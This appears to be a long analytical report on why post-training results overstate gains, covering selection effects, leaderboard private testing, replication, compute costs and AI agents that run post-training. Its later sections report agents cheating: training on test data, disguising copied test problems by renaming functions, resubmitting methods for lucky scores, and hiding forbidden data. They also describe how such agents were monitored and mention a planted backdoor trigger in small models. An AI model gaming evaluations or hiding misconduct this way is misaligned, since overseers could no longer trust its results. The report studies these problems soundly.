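Suppose that a group invents 20 variants of DPO, all exactly as good as DPO itself, and trains each of them once. Suppose also that repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2.27 points, about what Li measured for DPO on GSM8K. On average, the best of $n$ such scores exceeds the true mean by

$$\sigma\, m_n, \qquad m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

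where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from it falls below $z$. For 20 variants, $m_n$ is 1.87, so the winner appears to be 4.2 points better than it is.

| Variants tried | Winner's average lead, one run each (points) | Winner's average lead, five runs each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
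| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Five runs per variant cut the error by more than half, but a gain of 1.9 points is still large enough for a paper. Researchers can fix this with less compute by retraining only the winner with new seeds and reporting only the new scores. The luck of the first run doesn't affect the new scores, so on average they equal the true mean.

Publication can select lucky results even when each group tests only one variant. Suppose 20 groups each train DPO once and their own variant once, and every variant is exactly as good as DPO. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If groups write a paper only when their variant leads by at least two points, about five of the 20 will write one, and their average lead will be 4.0 points. All five papers would honestly report real experiments, but someone who read only those papers would wrongly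 conclude that DPO is easy to beat.

Selective publication is quite possible in preference training because a new loss can take only a few lines of code. According to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, the DPO trainer in TRL, a popular software library, already offered seven losses in 2024, with more on the way. Nobody knows how many other losses researchers tried and abandoned.

### Tuning and the choice of benchmark

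Unequal tuning adds to the problem. If researchers try nine settings for their own method and one for the baseline, they are again selecting the best of several results, which gives their method an average advantage of 3.4 points even if all the settings are equally good. Settings usually differ in quality, so the advantage can be larger. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in simulated environments, gives an extreme example. On one task, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a rival method, FOCOPS. A paper that promoted FOCOPS and left the other three at 0.3 would have reported a large and misleading win.

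Choosing which benchmarks to report gives researchers another chance to find a gain by luck. If a method is no better than the baseline and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, five independent benchmarks give a 23% chance of at least one "significant" gain. Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the true figure is somewhat lower. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) points out that researchers usually also choose which competitors to include and score those competitors themselves.

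Some training data raises scores on one benchmark far more than on others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data with a fixed training budget. Raising the share of conversations from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same website, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Researchers who used this data and reported only Arena-Hard would seem to have built a much better assistant.

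### Weak baselines in another field

The most thorough study of this problem concerns physics. Engineers solve the equations of fluid flow with numerical methods that mathematicians have refined for decades, and many papers claim that neural networks can do it faster. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found 76 such papers and checked whether each one used an efficient numerical method for the problem and compared the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. The second check was needed because any numerical method can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate.

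Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one condition. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the numerical method performed better in seven. In one highly cited paper, a thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold. In another, a network that had been 24 times faster than the original baseline was ten times slower than a better one. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains.

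McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that negative results were going unreported. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. They also examined 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than numerical methods. Only five of these abstracts compared its speed with that of a numerical method, whereas 61 of the 76 abstracts in the first group did. They call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Some researchers may have left out speed because their readers already knew the network was slower.

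The 79% figure shouldn't be applied to post-training, because many of the weak baselines arose when machine learning researchers didn't know which numerical method to use, while people who propose a DPO variant know DPO well. But McGreivy and Hakim blame much of the problem on researchers' freedom to make many choices after seeing the results and on rewards for positive results, and both fields share these conditions. In the controlled comparisons, most variants' advantages over DPO shrank or disappeared after equal tuning, as one would expect if the same thing happened in post-training. The comparisons don't show whether the cause was career incentives, lack of computing power or habit.

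### What is known about alignment papers

No survey seems to have counted how many preference-optimization papers repeat their training runs, report error bars or tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. Individual papers give some idea of common practice. *MetaDefense* (2025), on protecting models from harmful fine-tuning, answers a standard checklist question about error bars by saying that its gains are large and its experiments are too expensive to repeat. It calls this "standard in the LLM community", which is one group's impression and not based on a count.

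Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. When a survey finds zero cases among $n$ papers, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

which is 27.8% for ten papers. So the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers citing such a check. Navaie also coded the papers alone, so there is no measure of how reliable the coding is. A preregistered study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. If it also found none, the upper limit would fall to 11%.

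The pilot's measure has a weakness that a larger sample won't fix. A paper announcing a new result can rarely cite an independent replication, because outsiders usually first see the result when the paper appears. The pilot therefore suggests that researchers seldom arrange an outside check before publishing, but it provides little evidence of how often others check the work afterwards, as several groups did with random rewards.

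### How reviewers treat corrections

Many people in the field believe that reviewers accept new methods more readily than replications, which would lead researchers to write fewer replications. The NeurIPS organizers write in *MLRC 2026* that reproducibility studies are hard to reward by the usual standard of novelty. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who found that a paper on a new optimizer had badly tuned its baseline. The researcher posted the finding on Twitter but never wrote it up, expecting that the field wouldn't value such a paper.

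Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, and some critical work has been accepted at major conferences. A 2021 critique of reinforcement learning research, which they cite, won an award at one. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS, as did the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues, in a section for position papers. The evidence lacks a comparison of acceptance rates for new methods and for replications of similar quality, so the bias is plausible but unmeasured.

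Errors can survive for a long time. An OpenAI paper on training models to summarize, one of the founding works of RLHF, gave a formula for how far picking the best of $n$ samples moves a model's answers from their original distribution. Later studies used the formula to examine what happens when training pushes a reward too far, but it turned out to give only an upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether the correct value changes those studies' results.

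### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies also have an incentive to select results, because a high rank on Chatbot Arena brings press coverage and customers. Singh and colleagues collected data from the site between January and March 2025 and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. A company could choose which version to publish, so its published score could be the best of many.

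The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between those.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because choosing the best of many scores takes advantage of chance differences. The company's stronger objection is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, and the result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about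 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimates 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports a figure closer to LMArena's, at least for luck alone. If a model wins about half its comparisons and there are no ties, $v$ votes give its rating a standard error of

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{v}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{v}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's rating is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points above their average by chance. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 would score about 22 points above average. A 22-point lead over another model means a win rate of 53% against it. This small difference in quality can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

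LMArena also argues that the error fades as new users vote on the published model. New votes will remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from a real difference between versions. A version that uses more of the formatting Arena's users like will keep its lead however many people vote. LMArena thinks it is useful to help companies find such versions, while Singh and colleagues fear that companies will fit their models to one website. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since many of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

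Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score and allow each company at most three private versions at a time. If a company tests identical models and picks the best score, chance inflates that score less than half as much with three models as with 27. Arena chose a milder reform. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions and receive the results privately. If a company releases one of them, Arena treats its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, which the critics had also requested.

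Outsiders could count these private tests because the models appeared on a public website under false names. They have no similar way to count the training methods that companies tried and dropped.

### Refutations and replications

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the large conferences set up a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge a submission by its rigour and by the importance of the work it criticizes. The original researchers could respond during review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it concerns. The track would also accept critiques of results that reproduce but don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The paper that reported a gain from random rewards on Qwen contained such a result, and Chandak and colleagues criticized it and six other papers in a blog post.

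The objections to a track for refutations are good arguments for strict standards, but most of them apply equally to papers on new methods, which conferences accept by the thousand. One objection is that good critiques already get into the main conference, and another is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one that declared a defence against manipulated images ineffective, but whose authors later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Reviewers are also scarce, with NeurIPS receiving over 27,000 submissions in 2025.

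NeurIPS has adopted part of the idea. Its main tracks for 2026 include one for reproducibility but none for refutations. The reproducibility track grew out of a challenge that began in 2018, in which volunteers, many of them students, tried to reproduce published papers. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment and welcomes confirmations, failed reproductions and tests of whether a claim holds in new settings. Researchers must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They can then present it at the conference in December 2026, but it doesn't appear in the proceedings. It is too early to say whether the track will persuade more people to do such work.

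AI agents could greatly reduce the effort of replication. In the summer of 2026, the company Hugging Face invited people to point their coding agents at papers from ICML, another large conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The agents fully reproduced 266 papers (12%) and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. Many of the other cases remained open because code or data was missing or the tests were too small.

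The organizers of Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* changed the incentives by offering a prize for the best falsification or negative result and awarding as many leaderboard points for a falsified claim as for a verified one. But a single language model graded all the reports, and its verdicts often conflicted. An analysis posted in reply to ProCreations, the contestant in second place, found 405 claims that the grader had marked as verified in one report and falsified in another. In one case, an agent tested a mathematical statement at the exact value where it was supposed to hold and found it false, while another agent used other values and found it true. The grader accepted both results. Some of the falsifications were also mistaken, so the verdicts are better for finding papers that deserve a closer look than for deciding which papers are wrong.

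Agents may also help find what stops others from reproducing a paper with its released code. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate this on a large scale, using problems that people have reported on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Preregistration

In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before they run the experiment. For a new DPO variant, the plan could fix the benchmarks, the number of seeds and the tuning budget for each method. McGreivy and Hakim recommend going further with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal or conference promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Unlike the other remedies, this removes the reward for a positive result.

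The usual objection to preregistration is that much machine learning research is exploratory, so a plan may make little sense two months later. A registered report also adds a round of review, and the baseline model may be out of date within months. Nobody can tell whether a group ran the experiment before registering it. Preregistration therefore seems best suited to the final comparison, after the researchers have finished developing their method.

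Some researchers already register their plans and report every result. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests a method for detecting leaked benchmark questions, registered a plan to repeat four training experiments with three new seeds each. It reports all 12 new runs, even though they did not make its estimate more precise. But the researchers did this voluntarily, and none of NeurIPS's main tracks for 2026 is for registered reports.

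### Released models and answers

Publishing trained models and their individual answers makes a paper easier to check. It would have helped to settle the dispute over Qwen's starting scores, and it lets others rescore old answers after a company retires the model that judged them. *Phantom Gains* (2026) recommends seven practices for studies that claim models improve by training on their own output. Five require only a new analysis of records that a careful group would already have. One of the other two is training with at least three seeds, because the third seed changed the conclusion in one of the paper's own experiments.

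Storage and licences can make it harder to release models, but the main limitation is that researchers usually release the model that performed best. Others can then measure its quality more precisely, but they can't see the runs that did worse. If a released baseline is badly tuned, reusing it can also carry the problem from paper to paper. Conferences mostly encourage releases but don't require them. Even the NeurIPS reproducibility track only strongly recommends that researchers share their code.

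It would also help if papers stated how many variants and settings the researchers had tried. Suppose a paper reports a four-point gain from one run of each method, and the scores have the spread that Li measured. Luck alone would produce a gain that large about one time in nine if the researchers had tried only one new method, but it usually would if they had tried 20 and reported the best. Nobody can verify the number of attempts from the paper, but many groups already use software that records every training run, and they could publish that record with the results.

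## What university groups can afford and gain access to

A group that wants to check its results properly has to pay for extra runs. Comparing two DPO losses with five seeds each costs about $1,500 at late-2026 prices, which most departments could afford. Reinforcement learning runs long enough to show how a method scales cost far more. Some experiments need a developer's data and pipeline, so outsiders can't run them at any price. AI agents have made small experiments much cheaper to devise and run, but people may use the agents more to make new claims than to check old ones.

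### The published studies at today's prices

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. On 28 November 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 cost $2.95 per hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The lowest rates in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* for two newer chips, the GH200 and GB200, are $2.29 and $6.22 per hour. The costs below are based on these prices and on the assumption that the Allen Institute's extended reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 (224 GPUs for 21 days) used H100s.

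| Project | GPU-hours | Chip | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, about 240 small runs | 235 | H100 | $690 |
| *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* | 11,849 | H100 | $35,000 |
| Raoof and colleagues, 100 fine-tuning experiments | 16,000 | GH200 | $37,000 |
| Olmo 3.1, extended run | 113,000 | H100 | $333,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning at scale | over 400,000 | GB200 | $2.5 million |

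These prices are only a guide. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers paid about $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates, the DPO study would cost $32,000 or $42,000. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of chips, so prices may soon fall.

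The last project in the table is out of reach for nearly every university group, and even a modest version would be expensive. The curves fitted by Khatri and colleagues start only after about 1,500 GPU-hours per run. If a group compared ten recipes with three seeds each and stopped there, the 30 runs would take 45,000 GPU-hours and cost about $280,000, and the group would still have no data in the range where the curves fit well. At 4,000 GPU-hours per run, the upper end of Khatri and colleagues' first round of experiments, the cost would rise to about $750,000. At 16,000, the length of their later runs, it would be $3 million, more than their whole study cost. H100s are cheaper per hour, but they are also slower, which would offset some of the savings.

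"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" says that dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". DeepSeek, for example, used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and OpenAI increased its computation for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

### Cheaper ways to tune and repeat

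Repeating a small DPO run costs relatively little. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that each seed of a 7B Llama 2 model took about 30 GPU-hours for SFT and 49 for DPO. If these were H100 hours, running both stages with another seed would cost about $230 today. The researchers trained for only one pass through the data because they lacked the computing power for more.

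Choosing hyperparameters often costs more than the final training run. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained a 14B model for about eight days on two H100s, or 384 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $1,100. Trying all 24 DPO settings at that size would have cost about $27,000. The researchers instead tried them on a 0.6B model "to save energy and time", checked the best two on an 8B model, and used the better one for every size.

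Choosing settings on a 0.6B model was risky. The Tübingen group found that the best settings at that size were often poor for larger models. The check at 8B could have shown that a chosen setting worked badly, but it didn't cover settings already rejected at 0.6B, some of which might have worked well at 8B.

Short runs of the target model are a better way to save compute. If a group trains nine settings for 30% of the usual time and finishes only the best one, it uses the compute of $9 \times 0.3 + 0.7 = 3.4$ full runs instead of nine. This worked well at 4B in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, but the early ranking was less reliable at 14B.

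The same group released its training records and the benchmark scores of its intermediate checkpoints. Others can use them to test a search strategy without training any models, as the group did in simulations with 25 seeds per strategy. Strategies that learn from earlier trials beat random search when the budget was large enough. With shared records like these, many later studies can reuse runs that cost one group $35,000, but only for questions that the recorded data can address.

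### Fine-tuning closed models

Outsiders can fine-tune some closed models through the developer's API. OpenAI has offered this for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google for some Gemini models, and Anthropic for Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud. These offers have usually covered older or smaller models. The customer uploads data and changes a few settings, while the developer keeps the weights and controls the algorithm. A university group can therefore test how a dataset affects such a model, but usually can't test a new loss function.

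In work on emergent misalignment, open-weight models let Schreiber and Goldstein, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, save a checkpoint every few updates and find the point at which misalignment appeared. OpenAI gave them no such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its normal value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding skill, but they couldn't tell whether misalignment develops late in GPT-4o's training, as it did in the open-weight models. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o's interface in January 2027, other groups will probably be unable to repeat the GPT-4o experiment.

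### Downloading a large model and training it

Open-weight models give researchers more freedom than closed models and are no longer far behind them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on benchmarks. A university can download a model like this, but training it is much harder.

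The first obstacle is memory. Standard training with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each, and a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages take four bytes each. A 7B model therefore needs 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100. Li, who used one H100 for each DPO run, found full training at 7B infeasible. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 45 terabytes by the same calculation. Storing these values alone would fill 560 H100s, at about $1,650 per hour.

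LoRA saves most of this memory, but the GPUs must still hold the full model. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 70 H100s, or about 18 if compressed to a quarter of that size. Reinforcement learning also requires generating many long answers with the current model, often on separate GPUs, and the group needs software that splits the model across machines and keeps training stable.

Hosted training services can take over much of this work. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets researchers write their own training loop while the company runs the hardware. It too relies on LoRA. Small groups can now realistically run short experiments on very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA to train models with up to 671 billion parameters, with 43 updates on 5,400 examples.

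Public programmes can provide the hardware for longer runs. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives researchers time on public and donated computers. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips, and JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, has about 24,000. Isambard-AI could supply the 45,000 GPU-hours of the ten-recipe comparison in a little over eight hours, though the comparison would take somewhat longer because GH200s are slower than the GB200s it used. A group has to compete for an allocation with researchers from every other field, and may wait months for one.

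University groups would still lack developers' training data even if they had more hardware. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek released V4's weights with a paper of more than 50 pages, but only two paragraphs describe the data. Outsiders can use the weights to add a stage of training at the end. To test a change to an earlier stage, they would have to rerun everything after it, which requires the developer's prompts, reward signals and specialist models.

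### A proposal for small "analog" models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments make developers publish a smaller version of each frontier model, between 0.5% and 5% of the original's size. The developer would train it on the same data with the same objectives, distill the large model's behaviour into it, and release the weights within one to three months. The release would include a general description of the data and either the training scripts or equivalent documentation. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and then compulsory. The researchers work at Martian, an AI company.

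Their case rests on evidence that safety methods carry over from small models to large ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a 0.5B-parameter model and found a change to its internal activations that switched off the triggered behaviour. A translated version of that change reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in 1.5B and 3B models. Another team transferred similar changes from 1B and 3B models to an 8B one. These results are useful, but even the largest target model is the size of a typical university model.

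However, Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, and an analog of their largest model would have at most 34 billion. A distilled analog might behave differently from an ordinary small model because it learns directly from the large one. The researchers cite work showing that misalignment can pass from one model to another this way, but nobody has tested whether a large model's susceptibility to bad training data can too.

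The developers' likely objections concern cost, security and trade secrets. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an 8B analog at $92,759, including 5,700 GPU-hours to train it from scratch. This looks too low if the analog really has to see the same data as the original. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If an H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, the number of tokens it could process in that time is

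$$\frac{5{,}700 \times 3{,}600 \times 4\times 10^{14}}{6 \times 8\times 10^{9}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{11}$$

or 170 billion. Frontier models train on trillions. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at the November price. That is still a small expense for a frontier developer, so the error weakens the estimate more than the proposal.

An analog could help people copy the large model's abilities or get around its safeguards. The proposal's delay and pre-release security test are meant to reduce this risk. To protect trade secrets, the proposal doesn't require developers to disclose detailed data or training infrastructure. But the more a developer withholds, the less outsiders can learn about how it trained the original model.

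Distillation is the most serious limitation for research on post-training methods. A distilled analog would copy the results of the developer's post-training without going through the same stages. Researchers could use it to study behaviour and internal representations, but not to find out whether a new loss would help in the original pipeline. For that, they would need a small version of the pipeline, with its data and rewards, and the proposal doesn't clearly require one.

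### Agents that do the post-training

An AI agent can write training code, run it, read the results and try again, so part of a researcher's labour now costs a few dollars per hour. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well agents do this. In each task, an agent had internet access and ten hours on an H100 to improve a base model's score on one benchmark. Pairing four base models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks. The GPU time for all 28 cost up to $840, and agent fees ranged from under $35 to about $910.

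The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own general-purpose versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching models to follow the answer format, because the untrained models already reached 18.1% when the prompt included worked examples. Agents did better on narrow tasks. One raised a 4B Gemma model to 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which Google had also trained for many other purposes.

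These scores are already out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026) evaluates newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that improved results by giving agents a more structured way to plan, prepare data and keep records.

The agents were trying to raise a score, not to find out why a method works. Nearly all relied on SFT and spent their effort on data and settings. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, and just one run tried DPO. Some agents also cheated. An automated reviewer flagged Opus 4.6 for using test data or closely related material 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, the agent copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's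 score, but they note that the reviewer may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Later in 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) compared AI agents with human researchers. The team, from Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley, chose ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods and training a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

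The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fraction closed over three to five benchmarks, so a method that solved one benchmark completely but left another unchanged would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

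Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 were equally good, luck alone would put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. The agents' gains were real, though. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The comparison doesn't show how much better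 the agents would be than people who could also test and revise their ideas.

An agent cost about $4 per hour and a human researcher $150. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs on H200s cost another $516 at the November price of $6.88 per hour. A complete search therefore costs about $1,500 before evaluation, roughly the same as ten hours of a researcher's time.

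Anthropic's staff also had an agent train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. University groups can't do this, even with cheap agents, because they don't have access to such a checkpoint.

### More replication or more claims

Cheap AI labour helps people who check papers as much as people who write them. In the contest, agents examined more than 2,200 conference papers in 19 days, which would have been impractical with human labour alone. But a search like the one by Chen and colleagues produces a winning method that could become a paper every time it runs, while a replication happens only if somebody chooses an old claim to test, and it brings less reward. Unless those incentives change, the number of new claims will probably grow faster than the number of checks.

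For small experiments, cost is no longer a good reason to skip retraining with new seeds. After spending $516 on training 150 methods, a group could retrain the winner and a baseline with five new seeds each for $34. But one more seed of a 16,000-GPU-hour experiment costs about $100,000, and using an agent that costs $4 per hour barely changes that.

Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden data. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training and couldn't edit the paper later to fit the result. An automated monitor compared the paper with the code. University groups could copy this procedure cheaply, but a monitor based on the same model as the agents may miss the same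 problems they do. Human review costs much more. If a researcher spent 20 minutes on each of the 150 methods, the reading alone would take 50 hours and cost $7,500, five times as much as the search.
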